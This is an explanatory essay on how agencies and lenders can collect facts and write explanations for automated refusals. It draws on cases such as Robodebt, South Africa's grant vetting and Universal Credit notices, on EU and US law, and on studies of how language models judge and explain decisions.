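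Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the checks miss the context of informal livelihoods. The paralysis argument is strong against having caseworkers read 15 million bank statements a month, but weaker against having SASSA text the people it is about to refuse to ask, "Was this R700 yours?" Counsel for the other side made a similar point about in-person applications, which only a minority of new applicants would need.

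Online-only systems can also shut people out before any check takes place. Amnesty International interviewed 783 people between October 2024 and January 2025 for *Too Much Technology, Not Enough Empathy*, which found that digital systems for two of the main UK benefits were causing severe stress and leaving claimants in limbo, particularly those who were disabled, poor or not confident online. One claimant, who described herself as "quite illiterate", said she couldn't open the letters the department sent to her phone and couldn't afford a tablet. An Amnesty researcher said that success often depended more on fitting "rigid digital categories" than on being eligible.

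Amnesty campaigns on these issues, and interviews are better at showing how a system fails people than how many it fails. But the woman with the unreadable letters describes a fault that an agency could easily miss, because its records would probably show the letters as sent.

### Ask before acting

When two records don't match, the simplest remedy is to ask the person about it before anything changes. The question should be one they can answer from memory, such as "The tax office says you earned A$26,000 last year, and you told us you earned nothing from January to June. Did your job end before January?" The warehouse worker can answer that in one word. If the agency asks him only to confirm his income for the year, he will confirm it, and the agency won't learn when his job ended.

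Robodebt shows that asking people to explain a mismatch does little to protect them if the agency treats silence as an admission. Suppose an agency finds 1,000 mismatches, of which 200 are real overpayments, and writes to everyone. Of these people, 600 reply and establish whether they owe money. If the 400 who don't reply are like the rest, 80 of them owe money and 320 don't, but the agency will bill all 400 if it takes silence as agreement. Staff could instead check each case by phoning the person or asking the employer for payslips, which at 40 minutes a case would take about 267 hours. In practice the 400 won't be quite like the rest, because some know they owe the money and hope the agency will forget, while others have moved house or are in hospital.

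The agency should also record how many mismatches turn out to be innocent. If 80 percent do, as here, the matching rule itself needs fixing.

### Accept free text and evidence

A specific question helps only with a fact the agency already suspects. For everything else, people need somewhere to write in their own words and attach evidence, such as a discharge letter or a photograph of an eviction notice. A blank box marked "additional information" probably favours people who already know what officials consider relevant. It would be better to ask whether anything in the past few months made it hard for people to reply or changed what they live on, and to give examples such as illness, a death in the family or losing a home.

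People also have to be able to answer the same question outside the form. Denise couldn't have reached a box on page nine, but she might have answered a text message from her hospital bed, or her sister might have rung for her. The claimant who can't open her letters has to be able to answer by phone or in person at an office.

Somebody has to read what people send, and some people will disclose medical details that the agency doesn't need but then has to protect. An agency may also be tempted to add the box and then ignore what people write in it. A manager can check for this by pulling fifty refusals in which the person wrote something and seeing whether anyone opened the text before the decision. If nobody did, the agency would do better to remove the box, since people who fill it in will assume that someone has read it.

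### Let people correct the record

People can correct a false entry only if they can see it. Before acting on outside data, the agency should show the person the data, its source and its age. A South African applicant would learn much more from "Unemployment insurance fund, last updated 14 months ago" than from "alternative income identified".

The correction also has to last. SASSA repeats its checks every month, so someone who gets a mistake corrected in March could lose the grant again in April if the old entry is still in the database. The agency that finds the error should report it to whoever owns the record, and mark its own copy so that the next check doesn't undo the correction. If the same people keep reporting the same error, the corrections aren't lasting. This is separate from the right to appeal a wrong decision. An appeal comes too late for anyone who needed the money that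 month.

### Design with people who have been refused

Testers who already know the system, or whose own claims went through, are unlikely to notice which circumstances it leaves out. A designer with a salary and a private bank account may never think of families who share an account, which people in those families would probably mention within minutes.

In participatory design, the people affected by a system help decide how it works. To design an intake form this way, an agency recruits people it has refused, people who gave up halfway through applying, and the advisers who help them, and pays them all for their time. Each participant tries to enter a real case in the draft form while the design team records every fact the form has no place for. The team then changes the form, or the rule behind it, and the same people try again so they can see whether the agency listened.

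The people who come to workshops will be healthier and more confident than those who don't, so the team also has to visit hospitals and hostels. A dozen participants are too few to show how common a problem is. An agency can also hold friendly workshops while refusing to discuss the rule that causes most of the harm. Listing what changed beside each of the participants' requests makes that refusal harder to hide.

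The Australian and South African cases don't prove that workshops would have prevented the damage. Robodebt's designers had written warnings and went ahead anyway. In South Africa, though, refused applicants eventually explained what was wrong with the vetting in sworn statements that the government didn't contradict and that Twala relied on. The Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the case, counted 79 such statements from grant applicants. SASSA could have heard the same things at workshops in 2022, at little cost.

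### Language models that read free text

If a million people fill in a free-text box, no agency will have the staff to read every answer carefully. A language model can read them all, and it can recognise that "they kept me in on the 19th with my chest" means a hospital stay. That removes one of the main practical objections to asking open questions. But the model may respond to how people write as well as to what happened to them.

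*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this on American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. They were told to change the wording and keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a correction without money, or money. Two were the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, which are small and dated by the standards of late 2026. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each outcome. The main test used 1,000 complaints, held back until the hypotheses were fixed and rewritten into 72,000 versions.

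On average, style made little difference. Versions in the style of older, college-educated or better-off writers did slightly better, but the largest gap in the share receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on college and high-school styles. Since that model awarded money to only 8.6 percent of versions, the high-school style lost about one award in twenty, which is small but would add up over a million complaints.

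Rewording changed the results of individual complaints more than it changed the averages. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, one received money and the other didn't in 3.8 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3 percent for GPT-5-mini and between 2.6 and 3.3 percent for Jev. The average gaps can stay tiny because the changes go in both directions. If 19 people lose their money because of rewording and 19 others gain it, the average stays the same, but 38 people have a different result.

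Those percentages understate how much wording matters, because most complaints get no money however people word them. In 3.8 percent of pairs, only one version gets money, and in half of those, or 1.9 percent of all pairs, it is the first version. The first version gets money in 8.6 percent of all pairs. So when one version of a complaint gets money from GPT-4o-mini, another version has a 22 percent chance of getting none (1.9 divided by 8.6).

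Some of this inconsistency could come from rewriters accidentally changing facts. Two other language models checked a sample and flagged important changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites, though they seldom agreed on which ones. Leaving out the flagged rewrites barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency.

All three systems responded far more strongly to facts than to style. Priest had some complaints edited to add a documented bank error with a loss in dollars, and others to make the problem look like the customer's own mistake. The difference in outcome between these two kinds of edit was 49 to 387 times the largest average style gap in the same system. That is reassuring, since a model that ignored the complaint would also have shown no bias. But a documented bank error is about as plain as a fact can be, so the result is weaker evidence of how the systems would treat a hospital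 stay mentioned in passing, halfway through an angry paragraph.

One possible fix is to have a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain, polite style before the decision. On 500 complaints, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 percent and its status gap by 87 percent, and the model remained about as sensitive to facts. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reduction. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps, so younger and less educated styles did better. It didn't make individual decisions detectably more consistent in either system, probably because a standard rewrite is also a rewording. A majority vote over three standard styles reduced disagreement in GPT-4o-mini's money decisions only from 4.1 to 3.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

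Rewriting also makes complaints sound calmer and more formal, which could hide signs of distress that staff need to see. Priest therefore recommends giving the standard version only to the software and keeping the original for the record and for human review.

The study has no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it can't show whether the award or the refusal was wrong. Its writing styles are a language model's approximation of how groups of people write, and the real differences may be larger or smaller. It also didn't test human staff, who are inconsistent too, as the example of the customer who rang her credit card company twice shows. Newer models may well do better, but an agency can't assume so. The agency can check by running the same test on its own system with a few hundred old cases.

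Until a model passes such a test, it is safer to have it find facts than decide what people get. It could read Denise's message, note "in hospital from 19 March" beside her exact words, and ask her whether that is right. The agency's rule on hospital stays, or a caseworker, would then determine what happens to her payment. The model might still miss the hospital stay, but she would have a chance to notice the mistake before her payment stopped.

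## Deciding what the explanation must say

Even an agency that collects the facts carefully will refuse some people and stop some payments, and its software will usually write the letters telling them so. Someone has to decide beforehand what those letters contain. A useful test is to ask what the reader could do after reading each line. Denise can act on "send the form and we will restart your payments", but not on "in accordance with the regulations".

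### What to include

The letter should open with the decision and the payment amounts and dates it affects. If the letter says only "Your benefit has ended", Denise has to work out which payment won't arrive. Her agency knows how much it was going to pay her and when, so it can include those details.

It should then give every reason that would have been enough by itself to produce the result. Suppose the agency's records also put Denise's savings over the limit. If the letter mentions only the form, she will send the form, wait three weeks and lose the benefit again because of her savings. A statistical score can rarely be explained this way, because forty facts may each have moved it slightly. In that case the agency should list the facts that made the difference, though identifying them is a technical problem.

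The letter also needs to give the data behind each reason, with its source and age. The Australian warehouse worker couldn't have done much with "your income was too high", but he would probably have spotted the mistake if the department had written "A$1,000 a fortnight from January to June, which we got by dividing your yearly total from the tax office by 26". It also helps to mention obvious things the agency did not look at, because one of them may be the fact that matters.

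People also need to know what they could change to get a different result, or that there is nothing they can change. The agency should keep this advice separate from the instructions for challenging the decision. A woman who reads "you could apply for a smaller loan" may do so without realising that the lender had her salary wrong and should have approved the original loan.

The instructions for challenging a decision should include the deadline as a calendar date, every way to submit a challenge, and what happens to late ones. If the deadline is given only as "within one month", the reader has to work it out herself from a starting date she may not be sure of. Denise opens her letter eight days after the agency printed it, so a deadline one month from the printing date leaves her 22 days.

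Finally, the letter should make clear whether software or a person made the decision, and name a team that can change it. This matters most when several organisations are involved. A lender may blame the credit bureau, and the bureau may reply that it only supplied a score. The organisation that made the decision should answer for it, even if another company built the software.

### Two letters to Denise

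This is the whole of the letter that Denise's agency sent:

> 1 April<br>
> We did not receive your review form by 31 March. Your benefit has ended. We made this decision using the information we hold and the regulations that apply. You can find more information on our website or by ringing the helpline on 555 0100.

Here is a better one. It assumes that the regulations let the agency accept a late form from someone with a good reason.

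> 1 April
>
> We have stopped your disability benefit from today. You will not get the £420 due on 11 April, or later payments, unless we restart it. If you were ill or had another good reason for not replying, we can restart it. Ring 555 0142.
>
> *Why we stopped it.* We posted you a review form on 3 March and had not received it by 31 March. This is the only reason. We have not decided that your health has improved.
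>
> *What we looked at.* We checked our log of post and online forms up to the end of 31 March. We did not contact you, your doctor or a hospital, so we do not know why the form did not come.
>
> *How to restart your payments.* Send us the form, even if it is unfinished, and tell us why it is late. A hospital letter would help, but do not wait for one. If we accept your reason, we will pay you everything you have missed since 1 April.
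>
> *If you think we are wrong.* Ask for a review by 1 May by phone, by post, online or at any of our offices. You do not need new evidence, and someone else can ask for you. After 1 May, you can still ask if you tell us what delayed you. If you disagree with the result of the review, you can appeal to an independent tribunal. The Advice Centre, which is not part of our agency, can help you for free on 555 0177.
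>
> *Who is responsible.* Our software stopped this payment, and no member of staff looked at your case first. The Reviews Team is responsible for the decision. Anyone who answers 555 0142 can see your file and restart your payments. The team's manager is Helen Marsh.

| Poor letter | Better letter | Difference to Denise |
|---|---|---|
| "Your benefit has ended" | The missing payment, with its amount and date | She knows on 9 April that she has to speak to her landlord before the 15th |
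| No form by 31 March | The same fact, as the only reason | She doesn't waste a week collecting evidence about her lungs |
| "The information we hold" | The log the agency checked, and the people it didn't ask | She can see that nobody knew about the hospital |
| Nothing about putting it right | A late form, with the reason for the delay | She learns that pneumonia may count |
| A website | A date, four ways to ask, and free advice | Her sister can ask for her |
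| A general helpline | A team that can restart the payment | She doesn't wait fifty minutes for someone who can't help |

The better letter has about 300 words, while the other has fewer than 50. Some people will stop reading after the first paragraph, so that paragraph has to be enough on its own, which is why it includes the phone number. The letter doesn't express sympathy. Sympathy needs separate thought and can't replace any of these facts.

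Several lines in the letter would be false at Denise's agency today. The agency can't print "anyone who answers can restart your payments" until it gives those staff the authority. Drafting the letter before anyone builds the system is an easy way to find out which powers and records are missing.

### Universal Credit notices

The poor letter is realistic. In *You reap what you code*, Mears and Howes (2023) examined how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tells people about decisions on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. They worked for the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, and drew on interviews and on cases reported by welfare advisers.

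One notice, reproduced as a mock-up, demands £1,457.06 from a claimant because of changes to housing, children, take-home pay, other benefits and advances. It doesn't say what changed in any of these, or in which month, but it does tell the claimant that they are "in a minority of people who have received money they're not entitled to".

The department had a better explanation available, because its staff could open a screen showing each part of the award, month by month, before and after the recalculation. Universal Credit is replacing housing benefit, whose regulations require overpayment notices to show how the authority calculated the sum and which weeks it covers. So some people on the newer, digital benefit got less explanation than people on the old one.

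Letters refusing the benefit on residence grounds had a different problem. They were long but not personal. The department told people they hadn't shown a right to live in the UK that qualified them for the benefit, then listed the kinds of right. It didn't say which facts it had accepted or which rights it had considered. One woman in a refuge was refused because of her immigration status, although she also had rights as the carer of a child in education and as the wife of a European worker. Nobody had asked about either, and she couldn't tell from the letter whether they had been considered.

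Some notices got the deadline wrong. After a decision on 20 July 2022, one gave 19 August as the last day to ask for a reconsideration, but the legal deadline was 20 August. Software probably generated the date, so everyone who received that type of notice probably got the same error. None of the notices explained that the department could accept a late request up to 13 months after the decision if the person had a good reason. On monthly payment statements, claimants could see the appeal information only after clicking on a line at the bottom.

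When the department changed an old decision, its system replaced the original statement with a new one. One claimant who had received £780 for housing later found a statement showing £860. His adviser compared this to altering a bank statement. An explanation is of little use as evidence if the organisation can rewrite it afterwards, so the agency should keep and date every version.

A notice can also leave out money that someone could claim but isn't getting. The monthly statements listed the elements the system had awarded, but not the others that might apply. One caller to a food bank helpline was missing about £400 a month for a disabled nephew in her care because she didn't know she could claim it. A letter explaining every line of her payment would still have left this out.

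Mears and Howes can't show how common these faults were, since people with no problem rarely see an adviser. They also credit the department with much clearer housing figures, and several advisers liked having the whole claim online. The department may have fixed some of the faults since June 2023. Most of the faults Mears and Howes found came from templates and screen layouts, which the department could have revised without changing how it calculated the benefit. They suggest sending a short version and a complete one together, which seems better than choosing between them.

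### What the law requires in late 2026

The leading European case began when an operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she asked how the assessment worked.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in her position are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to describe in plain terms what the judgment calls "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), so a general leaflet on credit scoring wouldn't be enough. The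 company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, which few customers could use anyway. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

This right comes from the GDPR, so it covers fixed rules as well as AI. But like Article 22, it covers only decisions that software makes alone, and people have to ask for the explanation. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and Denise's rent would be due long before then. The ruling also doesn't require the decision letter to give a deadline for challenging the result or to name someone who can change it.

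Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes one of these gaps, because it also covers decisions in which a human took part. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports the European Commission's view, set out in draft guidelines, that human involvement doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk.

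The right in Article 86 has formally existed since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, because legislators did not postpone it. But the rules that define a high-risk system now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). People probably can't rely on the right until then. Many will wait longer because, under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already in use before the high-risk rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

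Even then, Article 86 probably wouldn't help Denise. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and "if no form by the due date, stop payment" is such a rule. The article also doesn't cover what the person could change or how to appeal.

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

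This system's great merit is that people learn of their rights without having to ask, but the reasons they receive can contain very little detail. The official commentary on the regulations advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or by how much. The applicant also has no general right to make the lender reconsider. An organisation can therefore meet all of these duties with a letter that leaves someone unable to act, so it would do better to treat them as a minimum.

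### How explanations affect readers

A team at Oxford ran some of the first experiments on explaining algorithmic decisions to the people affected. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented cases such as a driver whom software had refused the cheapest insurance. They wrote four styles of explanation, which gave the driver:

- the weight of each factor in the decision;
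- the change that would have altered the result, such as driving less at night;
- a similar past customer who went on to have an accident;
- the share of people of the same age or sex who qualified.

In one online study, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In another study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the differences were clear. They rated the similar-customer explanation as less fair than the one describing a change, and sometimes less fair than the other styles too.

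People who receive one letter have nothing to compare it with, so the result from the 325 people is closer to Denise's position. But it doesn't mean an agency can send her just any explanation. The statistical tests compared the styles with one another, so they don't show whether an explanation is better than none. The study also measured how fair a decision seemed, not whether anyone could use the explanation. One of 19 other people interviewed complained that a percentage for women in general "gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with".

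The effect is larger when researchers compare an explanation with no explanation at all. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release. The researchers attribute most of this difference to respect, since people took the explanation as a sign that the court cared whether they understood.

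In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) studied how much people want an explanation when they could have something else. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two invented hiring systems, and varied the systems' features at random to separate the effect of each feature.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
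|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes a suggestion, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A human will look again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an explanation less than half as much as a human decision. They did not value an explanation, or the right to a second look, noticeably more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value these things partly as a mark of respect, though applicants might also doubt that an appeal works in a system that makes so many errors. The choices were hypothetical and every feature was free. Participants also had to imagine what a "meaningful explanation" contained, and may have pictured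 something much better than a real lender or employer would send.

### When an explanation discourages appeals

In the Dublin study, explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. Their average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 out of 7 with no explanation to 4.33 when they learned how the AI had reached its recommendation. This supports a serious objection to giving explanations, which is that they may leave people worse off if they make wrong decisions easier to accept.

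Participants who learned only how the AI worked in general averaged 4.46, so that explanation produced most of the fall. But people can't tell from general information about a system whether their own ruling was right. The effect looks more like reassurance than understanding, although the study measured intentions in an imagined case, and the release gives no separate results for right and wrong rulings.

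Separate results for people rightly and wrongly refused would matter a great deal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 percent of each group appeal when they get no explanation. A reassuring letter cuts that to 20 percent of each group. A letter with facts people can check cuts it to 15 percent of those rightly refused, who can see that they would lose, but raises it to 65 percent of those wrongly refused. Both letters reduce total appeals from 300 to 200, but only 20 of the wrongly refused appeal after the reassuring letter, compared with 65 after the letter with facts.

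| Letter | Appeals against right refusals | Appeals against wrong refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Reassuring | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Checkable | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The reassuring explanation leaves 80 mistakes standing and the checkable one leaves 35, but a manager who judged them by the number of appeals would think them equally good. The difference shows in the share of appeals that succeed. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, that share stays at 10 percent with the reassuring explanation and rises to about 33 percent with the checkable one. A high share still reflects badly on the original decisions, but it suggests that the explanation is helping the people affected by mistakes to object.

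The objection therefore supports leaving out paragraphs about how carefully the agency tests its software, but it does little to justify giving no explanation, because people who get no reasons have to appeal without knowing what to dispute, or give up. The agency can guard against false reassurance by putting the facts it used next to the instructions for challenging them. It can also admit what it didn't check, for example by telling Denise "We do not know why the form did not come", which gives her a reason to ring.

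However well the agency writes, the person affected won't be able to spot some mistakes. One adviser in the Universal Credit research had to calculate a client's award independently to find that the back payment was £401 short. The department took more than a month to explain that its system had deducted money for a bedroom using housing costs it had already corrected. Hardly anyone could have found that from a letter, so the better letter gives Denise the number of a free adviser.

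## Producing explanations that are true and can be acted on

One missing form stopped Denise's payment, so her agency could write the explanation by hand. Many refusals are harder to explain. A lender's score may combine forty facts, and a housing office may have three separate rules that each exclude the same family. Software then has to work out which facts led to the refusal, and a language model may turn the answer into sentences. Either step can introduce errors into the letter.

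### Finding the smallest change

Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income in thousands and subtracting 10 for each missed payment. It approves loans for applicants who score at least 40. Marek earns 24,000 and has one missed payment on record. He scores 48 − 10 = 38, so the lender refuses him.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software makes altered copies of Marek's record and runs each one through the same formula. It discards the copies that still fail, and any that Marek couldn't bring about, such as one in which he is ten years younger. Of the rest, it reports the copy closest to his real record. In symbols, it looks for the *x′* that

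minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 40 and *x′* in *A*.

Here *x* is Marek's record, *x′* is an altered copy, *f* is the lender's formula, *A* is the set of records he could bring about, and *d* is the distance between two records.

Distance needs a definition because income and missed payments have different units. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests dividing the change in each fact by that fact's median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical applicant is from the middle one, and adding up the results. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments.

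| Change to Marek's record | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 25,000 instead of 24,000 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 1,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.125 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 48 − 0 = 48 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

Either change would get him the loan. The software reports the closer one: "If you had earned 25,000, we would have approved your loan."

The result depends heavily on how the team measures distance. In the same paper, an unscaled measure was tried on a model that predicted law students' grades, and the nearest alternative for one student included a previous grade average of −1.6. Dividing each feature's difference by that feature's usual spread fixed this. But if more than half of a lender's applicants have no missed payments, the spread for missed payments, measured as the median absolute deviation, is zero and the formula divides by zero. Someone then has to choose a scale, and that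 choice may determine whether the explanation tells applicants about their income or their missed payments.

With a neural network, the software can't try every possible record, so it starts from a randomly altered copy of the person's record and adjusts it in small steps, with a growing penalty for missing the target score. Different starting points can lead to different answers, all of them true. The paper recommends giving people several, since the smallest change may not be the easiest one to make.

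Advice to earn 1,000 more also works only if Marek can raise his income without changing anything else the lender counts. He might have to change employers, and a lender that rewards time in the same job could then refuse him again. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations often ignore links like this between facts.

### When the record is wrong

Now suppose Marek never missed a payment, and his bank recorded one by mistake. His correct score is 48, and he should have had the loan. "If you had earned 25,000, we would have approved your loan" is still true of the software, but it hides the error. He might work extra shifts for months to qualify for a loan he already qualified for.

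Restricting the search to things he can change makes the advice more practical, but it makes the mistake even harder to find. Nobody can go back and make a payment recorded as missed, so a careful team would remove missed payments from the options.

Mistakes like this are one reason Huang and Grote think counterfactuals serve recourse much better than contestability. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have got her the mortgage, she can see that hers is already low enough. But an error could be in any part of her record, and the bank might not send the one counterfactual that exposes it. They conclude that the bank would do better to ask her whether her record is correct.

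Discrimination is harder, because the record may be accurate. Kenji, another of their invented applicants, would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. An employer that tells applicants only the smallest change that would have got them the job might tell him about the experience. Huang and Grote think he should be able to use the counterfactual about race to challenge the decision, whether or not it is the smallest change. Someone has to find that counterfactual first, and it may involve a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. To rule out discrimination on five yes-or-no characteristics, an employer would have to check 31 combinations for each applicant.

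Even a revealing counterfactual may mean little to the person who gets it. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, which can cause fatigue, but this pattern probably doesn't apply to Yaojun because he has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. To object on these grounds, he has to know how both veganism and thalassemia affect iron levels.

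Huang and Grote's proposed remedy is to let people test several changes of their own. Marek could enter "missed payments: 0", see the result change to an approval, and ask the lender for proof that he missed one. This also makes it harder for the lender to choose whichever explanation suits it. Tries have to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People with only a few tries may waste them, so Huang and Grote suggest that caseworkers who know the law and the model should help people choose what to test. They admit that this would be expensive and don't say how much expense is reasonable.

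A testing tool seems more than Marek needs. A line in the letter reading "one missed payment, March 2026, reported by your bank" would show him where to look without testing. Testing is more useful when the facts are right but the person suspects the model uses them wrongly. Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He could have tested whether a different personality score would have got him an interview. Denise would gain nothing from such a tool, because her agency's software has no field for a hospital stay.

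### When a true reason gives bad advice

Marek needs to change only one thing. A true explanation can do more harm when several rules each exclude someone. In the example where Denise's savings are also over the limit, the letter mentions only her form, so she could correct the form and still be refused.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how often language models write such letters. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in, either of which makes it ineligible. Google's small model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing agency will still refuse it because of the home.

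The study calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, with everything else and the request itself left alone, would turn the refusal into an approval. If *x* is the application, *D* is the decision and Δ is the set of cited facts that the applicant may change, then an explanation is valid when

there is a *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ, and *D*(*y*) = approve.

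For the housing family, Δ contains only assets. The explanation fails because no value for assets produces an approval while the family owns the home. It would pass if it cited both assets and home ownership. In general, an explanation must cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Citing a single reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

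An agency can therefore see the problem in its own rules before it uses any language model. Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs and examined every combination of facts in them. Four sets control access to computer systems, and the others cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven sets, for 95 to 100 percent of refusals with two or more reasons, citing a single correct reason did not give the person a way to succeed. The exception was a set of access rules whose reasons all shared a fact. These percentages are shares of possible combinations, and real applicants may well have fewer problems at once.

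#### Why checking for truth doesn't help

Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals under these rules. Checking whether each explanation named a true reason worked well for refusals with one reason but was useless for those with several.

For refusals with several reasons, checking whether an explanation gave a reason that the rules had actually applied didn't help identify explanations that give recourse. Given one explanation that gives recourse and one that doesn't, the check picked the first 49 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Both kinds usually cite true reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would still have left the person with a refusal.

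Language models had the same problem when asked to judge whether the reasons were correct. Three models gave 84 to 89 percent of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but picked the better explanation only 56 to 62 percent of the time. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna picked correctly 97 percent of the time and Google's Gemma-4-31B 92 percent, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B only 67 percent. An agency that uses a model as a judge should therefore ask it whether acting on the explanation would work, and first check how often the model answers that question correctly.

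#### Which models and instructions do better

Stronger models made the mistake much less often. Five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave recourse in 92 to 99 percent of the refusals with several reasons. The range was 44 to 97 percent for medium-sized models that anyone can download, and 23 to 70 percent for small ones. When four of the downloadable models were allowed to reason before answering, their range rose from 40 to 77 percent to 89 to 99 percent.

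All groups of models did worse as the number of reasons increased. With four or more independent reasons, the small models gave recourse 12 percent of the time on average and the commercial ones 84 percent. These figures are rough because there were only 34 such cases. The people in these cases have the most to put right, and they could have several applications fail before they learn about the last rule.

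The wording of the instruction made a large difference to the smaller models. Here are the results for three of them, again for refusals with several reasons:

| Instruction to the model | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short explanation for the records | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Explain it to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
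| Name every rule that causes the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Include the smallest sufficient change, which software has worked out | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Explain every reason on a list that software has worked out | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking for exactly what would need to change surprisingly had no effect, though a team could easily assume that this instruction had solved the problem. Asking for every rule worked much better, and helped all 14 downloadable models that had started below 90 percent. Addressing the person helped mainly because the model could write more. Giving the models a computed list of reasons worked best for all three.

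An explanation that cites every changeable fact in the file will always pass if any change can help, but it may lead people to fix things that don't matter. When asked for every rule, 10 of the 11 small models cited more irrelevant facts than before. Leaving reasons out to keep a letter short is also risky. If a US lender lists only four reasons, as the official commentary suggests, a borrower turned down for five independent reasons could fix all four and still not qualify.

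Recourse validity is also a lenient measure, because an explanation can score well by naming the right facts without advising the person what to do about them. Arunkumar V therefore used software to extract the specific changes proposed in some explanations, make exactly those changes and rerun the decision. When the three models were instructed to tell the person exactly what would need to change, 81 to 86 percent of their explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17 to 21 percent led to an approval. When 13 models, including two of the commercial ones, explained the refusal to the person with no length limit, their advice worked as written in 8 to 56 percent of cases. A language model extracted the proposed changes and nobody checked its output by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, the highest success rate is far too low for a letter that tells a family how to qualify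 for housing.

Sometimes no advice can help an applicant, because a fact they can't change, such as citizenship, is enough for a refusal. In the three benefit systems, this was true of 45 to 86 percent of the combinations with several reasons. The study didn't test whether the models' explanations make this clear.

### When a language model made the decision

In those tests, fixed rules made the decision and a language model only described it, so anyone could check the description against the rules. If an agency also lets a language model make the decision, it has no written rule to check the description against. It can ask the model to explain the decision, but researchers have found that such explanations are only partly reliable.

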